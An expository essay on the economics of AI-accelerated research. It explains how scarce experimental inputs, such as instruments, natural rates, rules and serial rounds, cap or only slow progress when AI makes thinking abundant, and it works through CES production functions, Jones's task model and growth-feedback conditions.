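# Fixed and accumulable inputs in research: when scarce experiments cap AI-driven progress and when they only slow it

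## Research inputs that investment can add to, and inputs it cannot

Economists treat research as a kind of production, in which inputs such as people, machines and materials yield new knowledge. Dividing these inputs into two kinds helps show how far artificial intelligence (AI) can speed up research. *Cognitive labour* is the thinking, such as reading earlier findings, choosing a question, designing a test and interpreting the result. People do this work, and AI systems now do a growing share of it. *Experimental input* is everything else that research needs, including instruments, materials, computing for tests, patients and manual lab work. AI is making cognitive labour cheap but does much less for experimental input, so how much faster research can go increasingly depends on what the experimental input consists of and whether spending can add to it.

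A small microbiology laboratory uses both experimental input and cognitive labour. In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in small flasks to watch them evolve. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes the routine. Every day somebody moves 1% of each culture into fresh medium, where the cells multiply a hundredfold over 6.6 generations. Every 75th day somebody freezes the leftover culture as a fossil record. The experimental input includes the flasks, the medium, the freezer, the daily visit and the day that each growth cycle takes. The cognitive labour includes Lenski's judgement that 2,000 generations would be enough for several useful mutations to take over a population, as well as the analysis and the papers.

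The proportions of thinking and experimental work differ by field. Across research and development as a whole, Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts labour at about two thirds of spending. The rest pays for buildings, materials and machines such as microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators. Wages are only a rough measure of thinking, since they also pay for manual lab work such as diluting bacteria. Mathematics needs hardly any experimental input beyond computers. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, cites OpenAI, which posed roughly 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 722 resulting manuscripts in October 2026. Fields that depend on accelerators and telescopes are at the other extreme, because instrument time is limited however many ideas researchers have to test.

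### Pilots and planes

How much abundant thinking helps a field depends on how well it can substitute for the field's other inputs. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gives the example of an air force that needs both pilots and planes. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots does little. Economists call such inputs *complements*: plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. The scarce complement that limits output while the others are abundant is the *bottleneck*.

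Economists measure how complementary two inputs are with the *substitution parameter*, ρ (rho). When ρ is 1, the inputs are interchangeable, and a shortage of one hardly matters while the other is plentiful. As ρ falls, it gets harder to substitute one for the other. When ρ is 0, adding more of one input always helps, by less each time but without limit. Below 0, the inputs are complements, and if only one of them grows, research approaches a *ceiling*, a speed it can't exceed however much thinking is added. This ceiling is the worry behind Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. The further ρ is below 0, the lower the ceiling. The extreme case is like an air force that can use exactly one pilot per plane.

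Much of the disagreement about AI and research depends on ρ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts from a labour share of about 70%, close to Jones's two thirds, and sets ρ at zero, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. On that assumption, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour alone raises research effort about fivefold, and a hundredfold increase raises it about 25-fold, with no upper limit. Jones assumes that research tasks are complements, so even unlimited machine intelligence speeds up research by a limited factor as long as there are some tasks it cannot do. Spending shares cannot settle which assumption is right, because they reflect how much of each input laboratories use now, not what would happen if one input became a thousand times more plentiful. For capital and labour in the US economy as a whole, the range of estimates cited in *Explosive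 growth from AI automation* (2023) implies a ρ between about −1.2 and −0.14. That makes them complements, though much weaker ones than pilots and planes, and research may not resemble the whole economy.

Thinking can replace experiments to some extent. A good simulation rules out candidates before anyone has to make them, and a clever experimental design gets more information from each measurement. DeBardeleben accepts this but expects that some experiments will still be needed, because simulations depend on earlier measurements to be reliable, and reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. In one of DeBardeleben's examples, an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, teams of AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to make in the laboratory, and the instrument's schedule has room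 for two of them.

### Fixed for how long?

An *accumulable* input is one whose quantity grows when people invest more in it, such as instruments, robots and computers. A *fixed* input is one whose quantity or rate does not rise with spending over the period in question. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) makes the same distinction for a whole economy (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people can). It counts computers, robots, power plants and factories as reproducible, and land, space, minerals and sunlight as fixed. The paper argues that microchips and the plants that make them may well be the tightest bottleneck in the near future, even though they are reproducible. Some of the minerals used in the chips are fixed.

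Whether an input is fixed depends on the period in question. A laboratory with one microscope has only that one this week, whatever its budget, but it can have three within a year. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), the textbook that made the distinction between short and long periods standard, illustrates it with fishing. Nobody builds a boat because bad weather has changed the day's price. If a cattle disease raises demand for fish for a year or two, fishermen bring old boats back into use, and good wages keep sailors at home who would otherwise have signed on to a ship. If demand stays high for a generation, the trade builds new boats and trains new crews, and fish may end up cheaper than before unless fish stocks begin to run out. Boats are therefore fixed over a week but accumulable over a generation, while the stock of fish may be fixed over both.

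Whether labour counts as a fixed input depends on the period. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* remarks that economists could treat labour as fixed in the industrial age because raising people takes so long. If AI can do the thinking, investment in chips and power stations can add to cognitive labour within a year or two. Equipment then becomes the scarce input, whereas previously researchers were scarce and money could buy more equipment.

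### Four reasons why an input does not grow

An input can stay scarce for four reasons, each with a different remedy.

The simplest reason an input is scarce is that nobody has bought more of it yet. A lab with a queue for its microscope can order another. In other cases the money is available but the input takes a long time to build. The time between deciding to invest in an input and being able to use it is the *construction delay*, which ranges from weeks for a standard instrument to years for a chip plant or a large accelerator. During the delay, the input is effectively fixed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* raises the possibility that such delays limit the growth of equipment in general, so that even accumulable inputs cannot grow arbitrarily fast.

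A rule may also limit the input. Some facilities require a safety review before an instrument can run, and the law requires trials before a company can sell a drug. Spending does little to change a rule directly. Somebody with authority has to change it, which may happen quickly or never. *Explosive growth from AI automation* doubts that rules last long when a lot of money can be made by removing or evading them. It cites England, which for decades banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting textile machinery. People smuggled out both, and England had dropped the policy by the 1840s. I would be careful about applying this precedent to medicine, because the smugglers' customers abroad had no reason to want the ban, whereas trial rules protect patients, among others.

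Finally, the speed of natural processes may limit the rate of research. Cells divide, chemical reactions run and animals age at speeds set by their biology or chemistry. A larger budget can pay for more of these processes to run in parallel, but it doesn't make any of them faster.

A regulator can speed up an approval, and a firm can deploy hardware faster by hiring more crews, but no one can make a slow disease progress faster. Writers on the subject often group these limits together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models the human effort that AI-assisted work still takes, lists wet-lab experiments, clinical trial results, hardware deployment and regulatory approval as actions that no AI can shortcut, however capable. The paper is right that a drug designed in seconds would still face years of trials. A single trial may involve all three kinds of limit. The law fixes what the company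 has to show, money determines how many clinics and staff the trial has, and the illness determines how long it takes before treated and untreated patients differ.

### Throughput, latency and serial time

When a natural rate limits an experiment, as in Lenski's flasks, more spending can add experiments but cannot make each one finish sooner. At 6.6 generations a day, a population takes about ten months to reach generation 2,000. Many laboratories now run evolution experiments on 96-well plates, with a separate population in each well and robots doing the transfers. One plate holds eight times as many populations as Lenski had, and a room full of robots could look after thousands, but each population would still need about ten months to reach generation 2,000. These methods have greatly increased *throughput*, the number of experiments that finish per year, without reducing *latency*, the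 time one experiment takes from start to result. The generations have to come one after another because each inherits the mutations of the one before. Time that must pass in sequence like this is called *serial time*.

Biology accounts for less of the wait than it appears to, though. The bacteria go through 6.6 generations a day because Lenski chose to dilute the cultures a hundredfold once a day. A laboratory that transferred its cultures more often could fit in more generations, up to the limit set by the time a cell needs to divide, but it would be studying bacteria under a different regime. Growing the bacteria for 2,000 generations also took less than one of the nearly four years between the start of the experiment and the first paper, in December 1991. The rest went on competitions to measure fitness, analysis, writing and replies to reviewers, and AI could shorten a good part of that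 work.

Serial time also adds up across experiments when nobody can design the second until the first has given its result. Amodei writes that experiments and hardware design have a certain latency and need a certain irreducible number of rounds, though a great deal of work can also run in parallel. Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds, since a well-chosen first experiment lets the second test the main question directly. It does not shorten the wait within a round, which is why Amodei, who expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

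### Amodei's limiting factors

The same essay lists five things that Amodei guesses would hold back a very large supply of very intelligent AI. They are grouped differently from the four reasons above.

| Limiting factor | Examples in the essay | Why the input does not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals; hardware; communication with people; existing software | Nature sets the rate for cells and animals; much of the rest awaits purchase or construction |
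| Need for data | Too little accelerator data to choose between theories in particle physics | It takes long to build |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies in orbit around one another | Nature |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials; people's habits; the behaviour of governments | A rule, or something that works like one |
| Physical laws | The speed of light; the minimum energy for erasing a bit; limits on how densely transistors can sit on a chip | Nature, with no way round |

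Two of these entries do not fit the list well. The speed of the outside world covers several different constraints. A scientist today may have to wait on both a mouse and outdated software, but someone could rewrite the software within days. Intrinsic complexity is hardly an input at all. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. More experiments would not help much either, so intrinsic complexity may be better seen as a limit on what research can find out than as a bottleneck on its speed.

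Amodei then distinguishes the short run from the long run. Constraints that are hard in the short run may give way later, because intelligence can work on the constraints themselves. It could find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the clinical trial system. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, and expects intelligence to work around them over time, though never completely, and never around physical laws. For Amodei, the open question is how fast this happens and in what order.

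Replacing a mouse with a dish of cells goes further than the accumulation in Marshall's long period, when the fishing trade gets more boats. It makes the scarce input unnecessary, without speeding up the biology of mice. Accumulation has a long record, with prices and delivery dates, but researchers mostly learn whether there is a way around a given experiment by looking for one. Amodei's examples are possibilities, so they give little idea of how long the search takes. An input that nature fixes can therefore stop being the bottleneck, but nobody can predict the date well enough to budget for it.

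DeBardeleben's instrument schedule has two places. If nobody can ever add a third, the programme will measure two materials at a time, however many compositions its agents propose, and the bottleneck caps progress. If the laboratory can order another instrument, the shortage only slows progress, though another may appear elsewhere afterwards. *Explosive growth from AI automation* points out that some limit on resources must hold eventually, and that what matters is whether it holds soon. Sunlight is a fixed input, for example, but by that paper's figures the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from it as people now use.

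## How fast research can go while experiments stay fixed

The simplest case to work out is one in which AI supplies as much thinking as anybody wants while the number of experiments stays at today's level. Economists do this with a *production function*, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Here the inputs are cognitive labour, C, and experimental input, E, and the output is research speed, R:

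R = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 today, so R = 3 means research runs at three times its present speed. The exponent ρ is the substitution parameter. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much thinking matters at the start. If a is 0.5, then 1% more thinking raises research speed by half a percent. For a laboratory that spends its money well, a is also the share of the budget that goes on thinking, because if a dollar of thinking added more than a dollar of experiments, the laboratory would move money into thinking until both added the same amount.

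### Deriving the ceiling

When ρ is negative, C^ρ is 1 divided by a power of C, so it shrinks as C grows. At ρ = −1, a hundredfold increase in thinking takes it from 1 to 0.01. If C grows without limit, the whole thinking term goes to zero. E is still 1, and what remains is the ceiling:

R = (1−a)^(1/ρ)

With a = 0.5 and ρ = −1, the ceiling is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so unlimited thinking at most doubles the speed of research. The table shows research speeds for a = 0.5 and a fixed number of experiments. It extends a Forethought table that lists only the ceilings.

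| ρ | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ) | Speed with 10 times the thinking | Speed with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

For a tenfold increase in thinking, the choice of ρ makes fairly little difference. At a thousandfold the answers run from 2 to 32. A few years of experience with AI assistants will therefore not tell anybody much about where the ceiling is. Existing estimates of ρ have a similar weakness. As Forethought points out, they often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, and nobody has checked that ρ stays the same over a thousandfold change. (What value it takes in AI research itself is in dispute.)

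The ceiling also depends on the weight a. If thinking is two thirds of the cost of research instead of half, the ceilings for the three negative values of ρ are 3, 16 and 243. A field that spends nine tenths of its money on instruments and materials can gain at most 11% from unlimited thinking when ρ is −1.

### Jones's task model

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, splits research into a large number of tasks instead of two inputs. Task results combine through the same kind of formula, with θ in place of ρ. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some of them, and a laboratory gives a task to a machine when the machine does more of it per dollar. The laboratory then spreads a fixed budget over the tasks to make the fastest progress it can. How much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good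 it is at them, and θ.

Jones first supposes that machines get better at the tasks they already do, which account for about a third of research spending. With ρ at −1, even infinitely productive machines raise the speed of progress to at most (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25, times today's, because people still do the other tasks at the old pace. This limit is too high, since AI cannot replace much of the equipment and materials in the non-labour third. If AI does only half of the non-labour tasks, the limit drops to (5/6)^(−2), or 1.44.

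In these two calculations researchers are the scarce input, so getting past the limit requires AI to take over their tasks. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of what people now do, progress could go four times as fast, and if they took over nine tenths, 225 times. Jones warns that such multiples are further out of reach wherever telescopes and centrifuges remain important, and the formula gives an idea of how much further. The figure of 225 depends on every non-labour input becoming infinitely productive along with AI. If AI instead does nine tenths of the human tasks at no cost while instruments, materials and buildings stay as they are, 40% of the original costs remain, a third for the equipment and a fifteenth for the people. The limit then falls from 225 to 0.4^(−2), or 6.25.

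These numbers depend on ρ being −1. Jones takes that value from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated ρ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But the estimates come from variation in the people on a project rather than the equipment, so they show how well one researcher's contribution substitutes for another's. Clever analysis may substitute for a missing instrument better or worse than that.

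Jones also argues from history, comparing computers with the economy around them in an April 2026 talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). Over five decades the computing that a dollar buys has grown about 10^17-fold, while total productivity has grown about threefold. A strong bottleneck would produce a gap like that, but so would computing having a small share of costs. At ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, an input that takes 2% of costs and becomes 10^17 times more productive raises output only about twofold. Statistical software is a better example, since analysing data is a large part of what economists do. A regression that would take a lifetime by hand now takes seconds, yet Jones doubts that economists' understanding has advanced ten times faster as a result, while admitting that it is hard to say how to measure this.

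### Fixed experiments or a fixed budget

The ceiling formula holds the number of experiments fixed, whereas Jones holds the budget fixed. Calling an input "fixed" blurs the two. The difference is large, for example, when a laboratory spends two thirds of its money on thinking, ρ is −1, and AI then does all the thinking for free.

If the number of experiments is fixed, the ceiling is (1/3)^(−1), or 3. If only the budget is fixed, the laboratory can spend the money it saves on thinking on experiments, raising their share of the budget from one third to all of it. It can then run three times as many experiments, and the ceiling triples to 9. Jones's formula gives 9 directly, as (1/3)^(−2), because it already includes this shift in spending. The ceiling rises in proportion to the budget, so a laboratory with twice the money can run six times as many experiments as it did originally, and its ceiling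 is 18.

| What happens | Experiments (today = 1) | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −1 | Ceiling with one pilot per plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of experiments stays fixed | 1 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| The budget stays fixed | 3 | 47 | 9 | 3 |
| The budget doubles | 6 | 94 | 18 | 6 |

The last column returns to the example of the air force that can use exactly one pilot per plane. Free pilots don't help it if it can't buy more planes. If it can, and pilots used to take two thirds of its budget, it can spend that money on planes and fly three times as many.

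The 9 can be derived from a laboratory that does one project at a time, with two years of thinking followed by a year of experiments. Once the thinking takes no time, the laboratory finishes a project every year instead of every three years, which is a speed of 3. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which implies that a program can't run more than three times faster if a third of its running time can't be shortened. Jones notes that the law corresponds to ρ = −1. The money previously spent on thinking can then equip two more laboratories, and the three together finish three projects a year, nine times the original rate. Eliminating the thinking time makes each result arrive two years sooner, but the extra laboratories only increase the number of results, because each project still takes a year.

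In practice, thinking gets cheaper gradually. When it costs a tenth of what it did, a laboratory with a fixed budget reaches a speed of 3.4, and one with a fixed number of experiments reaches 2.5. When it costs a thousandth, the speeds are 8.0 and 3.0. By then, further improvements in AI barely speed up the laboratory with a fixed number of experiments, because it is practically at its maximum speed.

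The ceiling of 9 depends on laboratories being able to buy more experiments at today's price. Jones has each laboratory take prices as given because research and development is only about 3% of the economy. That seems reasonable for electricity and buildings, but less so for specialised instruments that only laboratories buy. If every laboratory tripled its orders in the same year, manufacturers could not fill them, the price would rise, and the extra money would buy hardly any extra experiments. The ceiling would stay near 3 until manufacturers had expanded. In an intermediate case, where every 1% increase in the number of experiments raised their price by 1%, tripling spending would buy only 1.7 times as many experiments, and the ceiling would be 5.2.

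The funder also has to let the laboratory keep the savings. A funding agency that used to pay for researchers' time could cut the grant instead. But at a ceiling of 9, each research dollar buys nine times as much progress as it does today, which is a reason to spend more on research. If funders do, the last row of the table applies.

### A ceiling on speed is not a ceiling on knowledge

A laboratory at its ceiling goes on discovering things. R is a speed, and the level of technology, or *knowledge stock* A, keeps building up as long as R is above zero. Growth economists usually write this as

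dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ

where dA/dt is the knowledge added per year. If φ is above zero, existing knowledge makes further progress easier, and if it is below zero, each advance makes the next one harder. λ allows for duplicated effort and equals 1 when there is none. Now hold R constant. If φ is below 1, the equation implies that A^(1−φ) goes up by the same amount every year, so in the long run A grows as t^(1/(1−φ)). For φ = 0 that means steady growth in a straight line, and for φ = −1 it means growth with the square root of time.

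Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, argue that a range of paths lies between exponential growth and stagnation, although economists tend to regard anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. Along these paths the growth rate falls towards zero while the level still rises without limit. How far the level rises over a century depends on φ. In the table, knowledge starts at 1 and initially grows 2% a year, with λ at 1. In the last column, research runs three times as fast, as it does in the laboratory that gets unlimited thinking but no more experiments.

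| φ | How knowledge grows in the long run | Level after 100 years at R = 1 | Level after 100 years at R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponentially | 7.4 | 403 |
| 0.5 | as t² | 4.0 | 16 |
| 0 | as t | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| −1 | as √t | 2.2 | 3.6 |

With constant R, tripling the speed of research produces 300 years of progress in 100, so the last column also shows where the slower world would be after 300 years. At φ = 0, tripling R raises growth from 2% a year to 6% at first, but after a century growth is down to 0.9%, compared with 0.7% had R stayed at 1. Jones also expects a surge in AI capabilities to have larger effects at first than later, because the evidence indicates that φ is below 1 both for the economy as a whole and for Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

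All this assumes that somebody keeps paying for research at the same rate. Groth and colleagues work out what a planner maximizing people's welfare would do when the population is constant and φ is below 1. Knowledge keeps growing if the planner counts future generations equally, but if the planner gives them even slightly less weight, everybody ends up making goods and nobody does research, because the same amount of research increases knowledge by a smaller and smaller percentage. A ceiling on speed could therefore end progress indirectly, by making research seem not worth doing. In that model, research takes people away from other work. Cheap AI would reduce that loss, but experiments would still cost money.

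### Hurrying costs extra

The exponent λ covers one reason why extra money can't fully make up for less time. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, describe *time compression diseconomies*, meaning that spending at twice the rate for half as long gets less done. They argue that this is part of why rivals find it hard to copy what a successful firm has built up. One of their examples is a British lord's lawn, which took good soil, the finest seed, and five centuries of watering and mowing. Another is that students on a one-year business degree may learn less than those on a two-year degree, even if the school doubles every input except time. On their account, "crash" research programmes also typically achieve less than programmes that spend less each year over proportionally more years.

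When λ is below 1, doing the same research in less time produces less knowledge. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0, a programme that runs at double speed for one year adds 84% of the knowledge it would add in two years at normal speed. A sponsor with enough money can accept that loss. Dierickx and Cool's evidence on research comes from studies of the 1960s, and they note that many kinds of accumulation show no such effect, so the size of the loss in any given field is an open question.

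*Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018), a later encyclopaedia entry, links these costs to the productivity of the process, its cycle time and limits on how much it can absorb at once. AI could help with absorption where results pile up because nobody has had time to analyse them, but it can't shorten a cycle whose length depends on how fast cells grow.

### Rounds that have to follow one another

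When nature sets how long each experiment takes, the production function omits a limit on speed, because E measures throughput and not latency. A programme that needs ten successive six-month rounds of experiments takes five years, whether one laboratory works on it or a thousand.

Extra laboratories can still increase the progress made in each round. Suppose a team tries a number of variants in every round and starts the next round from the best one, and the quality of the variants follows a normal distribution. The best of 10 variants will on average lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the best of 100 about 2.51. For a million variants the figure is about 4.86, which the approximation formula by Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability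 density function*, matches to within 0.01. For ten billion it is 6.45. The gain keeps rising with more variants, but extremely slowly. Andrew Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations for n variants, where ln is the natural logarithm. By that bound, doubling the gain from a million variants would take more than 10^20 variants.

If gains add up from round to round, ten six-month rounds of 10 variants each give a total gain of 15.4 standard deviations after five years, from 100 trials. One round of a million variants gives a gain of 4.86. A team that could try a million variants in every round would pass 15.4 in its fourth round, after two years. Running 100,000 times as many trials per round would therefore save three of the five years.

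The bell curve may understate the value of wide searches. In the San Francisco Fed talk, Jones describes research as walking down a corridor of closed doors, most of which open on a broom closet and a few on a palace. If a field's best outcomes are that far from its ordinary ones, trying many things at once helps much more than it does with normally distributed variants.

How many trials to run at once is partly a matter of money. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, study an engineer who has a list of possible designs, one of which is right. Every test costs money and every round of tests costs time. Testing one design at a time wastes the fewest tests, since the engineer stops on finding the right one, but it takes the longest. With a hundred equally likely designs and six-month rounds, the options look like this:

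| Plan | Average number of tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 at once | 100 | 6 months |
| Batches of 10 | 55 | 2.75 years |
| One at a time | about 50 | about 25 years |

Testing many designs at once saves time but takes more tests, so it makes most sense when tests are cheap and delays are costly. Drug companies moved from trying perhaps 5 to 10 compounds per round to trying hundreds or thousands after new chemical methods cut the cost of making and testing a compound by orders of magnitude. For car makers, computer simulation cut the waiting time for some tests to almost nothing, so engineers could learn from each test before running the next. AI would probably push slow experiments in the direction the drug companies took. It makes designing and analysing a test cheaper without shortening the wait, so it makes sense to run more tests side by side and discard more of the results.

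But the engineer in this model has the full list of designs from the start, and later rounds only eliminate candidates. A team can't test everything at once when the second round's candidates depend on the first round's results. It may get round this if it can list the possible results beforehand and prepare an experiment for each. A programme of ten rounds, each with two possible results, needs at most 1,023 different experiments. With enough money, the team could run them all together and then see which path applied, finishing in six months instead of five years. With ten possible results per round, it would need more than a billion experiments. No amount of money would speed up Lenski's experiment with evolving bacteria in this way, because each generation grows from the one before.

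The number of successive rounds also depends on how a problem is structured, and thinking can help with that. Loch and colleagues repeat an example from the economist Herbert Simon about a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar who has to guess the whole combination faces 100^10 possibilities and will try half of them on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs about fifty tries per dial, or 500 in total. Ten burglars working at the same time, one on each dial, would need at most a hundred tries each.

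Engineers call a design *modular* when its parts work independently, like the dials of the faulty safe. In Loch and colleagues' model, the cost of testing a modular product rises more slowly than the number of its parts, but it rises exponentially if every part affects every other. Engineers can often choose to make a new product modular, and AI could help them do so. But a biologist who wants to know what a drug does to a whole animal has to test the organs together.

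## How research speeds up when experiments can be added

Laboratories order new instruments every year, so the number of experiments rarely stays at today's level for long. When E grows, the ceiling rises with it. With ρ below 0 and as much thinking as anybody wants, the production function comes down to

R = (1−a)^(1/ρ) × E

Research speed is then a constant times the number of experiments. If a field increases its number of experiments by 10% a year, its research speed also grows by 10% a year, whatever the value of ρ, for as long as the increases continue. In the table, a is 0.5, thinking doubles every year, and the number of experiments either stays fixed or grows by 10% a year.

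| Research speed after | ρ = −1, fixed experiments | ρ = −1, growing experiments | ρ = −0.2, fixed experiments | ρ = −0.2, growing experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 5.2 | 10 | 22 |
| 20 years | 2.0 | 13 | 24 | 139 |
| 30 years | 2.0 | 35 | 30 | 487 |

Research speed grows at a weighted average of the growth rates of thinking and experiments. The weight on thinking is the share of its budget that a laboratory would spend on thinking if it spent its money well. When ρ is negative, that share shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes plentiful. At ρ = −1, research speeds up by 42% in the first year but by 10% in the tenth. At ρ = −0.2 the growth fades more slowly, to 27% in the tenth year and 12% in the thirtieth.

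The difficulty of replacing experiments with thinking therefore determines the size of the early surge, and after that the growth of E determines how quickly research speeds up. With unlimited thinking, the field with ρ at −0.2 runs 16 times as fast as the one with ρ at −1. If both add 10% more experiments each year, the slower field reaches any given speed 29 years after the faster one, and that gap stays constant.

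Knowledge grows more slowly than research speed if each advance makes the next one harder. Dividing the equation dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ by A gives a growth rate of R^λ / A^(1−φ). This rate can only stay constant if the top and the bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run

growth rate of knowledge = λ × g_E / (1−φ)

where g_E is the growth rate of experiments. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, a field that adds 10% more experiments a year raises its knowledge by 3.3% a year.

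Economists have long used the same formula with researchers in place of experiments. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, and human biology limits how fast a population grows. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, uses this to explain why the fastest sustained economic growth on record is of the same order as the fastest population growth, about 3% a year. Once AI does the thinking, the scarce input is equipment, which can grow much faster than a population. China's economy, including its buildings and machines, grew by around 10% a year for long stretches.

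### Lab equipment and plant breeders

The idea that research runs on things money can buy goes back to a paper about trade. *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (Rivera-Batiz and Romer, 1991) examines whether two similar rich economies would grow faster in the long run if they opened up to each other, and it works out the answer for two models of research. In the first, research needs only skilled people and existing knowledge. In the second, now called the *lab equipment* model, research uses the same mix of inputs as manufacturing, including machines. To do more research, a country in the first model has to move skilled people out of other work, whereas in the lab equipment model it can spend more of its output on research.

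Trade in goods alone, without any exchange of ideas, was enough to raise long-run growth in the lab equipment model but not in the other model. The difference between the models matters even more for AI. The lab equipment model treats skilled thinking as something a laboratory can buy, like a centrifuge. That was a simplification in 1991, when skilled thinking was the part of research that spending could barely increase, but it gets closer to the truth as AI does more of the thinking.

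Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, explains why a shortage of ideas is unlikely to hold research back. In his model, new ideas are combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. The number of possible crosses grows far faster than the number of varieties.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which 1% of all pairs of ideas are useful. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The 149 ideas then make 6,076 unexamined pairs, which yield 61 more, for a total of 210. The next four rounds bring the total to about 320, 610, 1,900 and 19,000.

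No laboratory could keep up with this, because somebody has to test every pair. Suppose a station can test 4,000 pairs in the first round and expands its capacity by 10% each round. After six rounds it has about 410 ideas instead of 19,000. These make 83,000 pairs, of which it has tested 31,000, and the backlog keeps getting longer. The number of useful ideas it finds per round grows by 10%, the same rate as its capacity. Weitzman concludes that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in generating new ideas than in turning an abundance of them into usable form.

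AI can also do part of the processing by discarding pairs that are bound to fail. That raises the share of useful pairs among those the station tests, perhaps a great deal, but the share can't go above 100%. Once the screening is as good as it can be, the number of useful ideas again depends on the number of tests.

### When output pays for the experiments

So far we have taken the growth rate of experiments as given. In reality, laboratories buy experiments with part of the economy's output. New knowledge improves technology, which raises output and pays for more experiments, and those experiments produce more knowledge.

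Whether this loop dies down or builds up depends on two numbers. The first is *r*, the returns to research, which equals λ/(1−φ). If research input rises permanently by 1%, knowledge ends up r% higher than it would have been. The second is *d*, the returns to scale on accumulable inputs. If every input that investment can increase rises by 1% and technology stays the same, output rises by d%.

Suppose output rises by 1%, and people keep spending the same shares of it on research and on machines. The extra research then raises output by r% and the extra machines by d%. Spending the same shares of this (r + d)% gain leads to further rounds of growth. If r + d is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the total rise comes to 1/(1−r−d)%. If r + d is above 1, each round is bigger than the last and growth keeps accelerating.

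Erdil and Besiroglu derive this condition, r + d > 1, for a model in which all inputs other than knowledge accumulate. They take r to be about 0.32, an estimate for the whole US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so d has to exceed about 0.68. In principle d should be 1 if every physical input can accumulate, because a second copy of all the factories, machines and workers would produce as much as the first. At present workers can't be accumulated, so d reflects only capital, which earns about a third of income. Then r + d is about 0.65, and an initial 1% gain in output grows to 2.9% before stopping. AI that could do all the work would turn labour into something people can build, and d would rise to nearly 1.

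Trammell and Korinek's review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025) finds that if AI takes over research but producing goods still needs people, growth accelerates without end only if r exceeds 1 by itself. With r at a third, automating research raises long-run growth by half. They add that the initial effect could be much larger, because spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2% of US output and could increase a lot. By their figures, if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could do the work of about ten million researchers, roughly as many as exist.

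The estimate of r is uncertain. One of the studies that Trammell and Korinek cite corrects for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession, and gets about 0.6, which would lower the threshold for d to 0.4. In an appendix on population growth, Erdil and Besiroglu themselves use values of φ and λ that imply an r of 1, which would mean that any accumulable input at all was enough. The value of r also differs greatly between industries. For semiconductors it is about 5, assuming the industry got no help from progress elsewhere.

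Even when growth accelerates, it can take a long time to become very fast. With d at 1, r at 0.32 and λ at 1, the growth rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's model eventually becomes proportional to output raised to the power 0.24. A tenfold rise in output then makes growth about 1.7 times as fast. An economy growing at 10% a year would take 28 years to reach 30% growth, and would become a hundred times as large in that time.

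Trammell and Korinek describe another way in which output could limit the pace of research. Researchers need some information that comes only from using products and running factories, and computing cannot replace it. If this information complements the other inputs to research, progress can go no faster than the economy that generates it. The information accumulates, though nobody invests in it directly.

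The loop also needs someone willing to pay for the research. In many growth models, companies innovate to earn a profit until a rival brings out something better, so faster progress gives each innovation less time to earn back its cost. Trammell and Korinek point out that many of these models use lab equipment as the only input to research and still predict steady growth, because companies would stop investing if progress sped up too much. Publicly funded research doesn't have this problem, but it depends on how much governments choose to spend.

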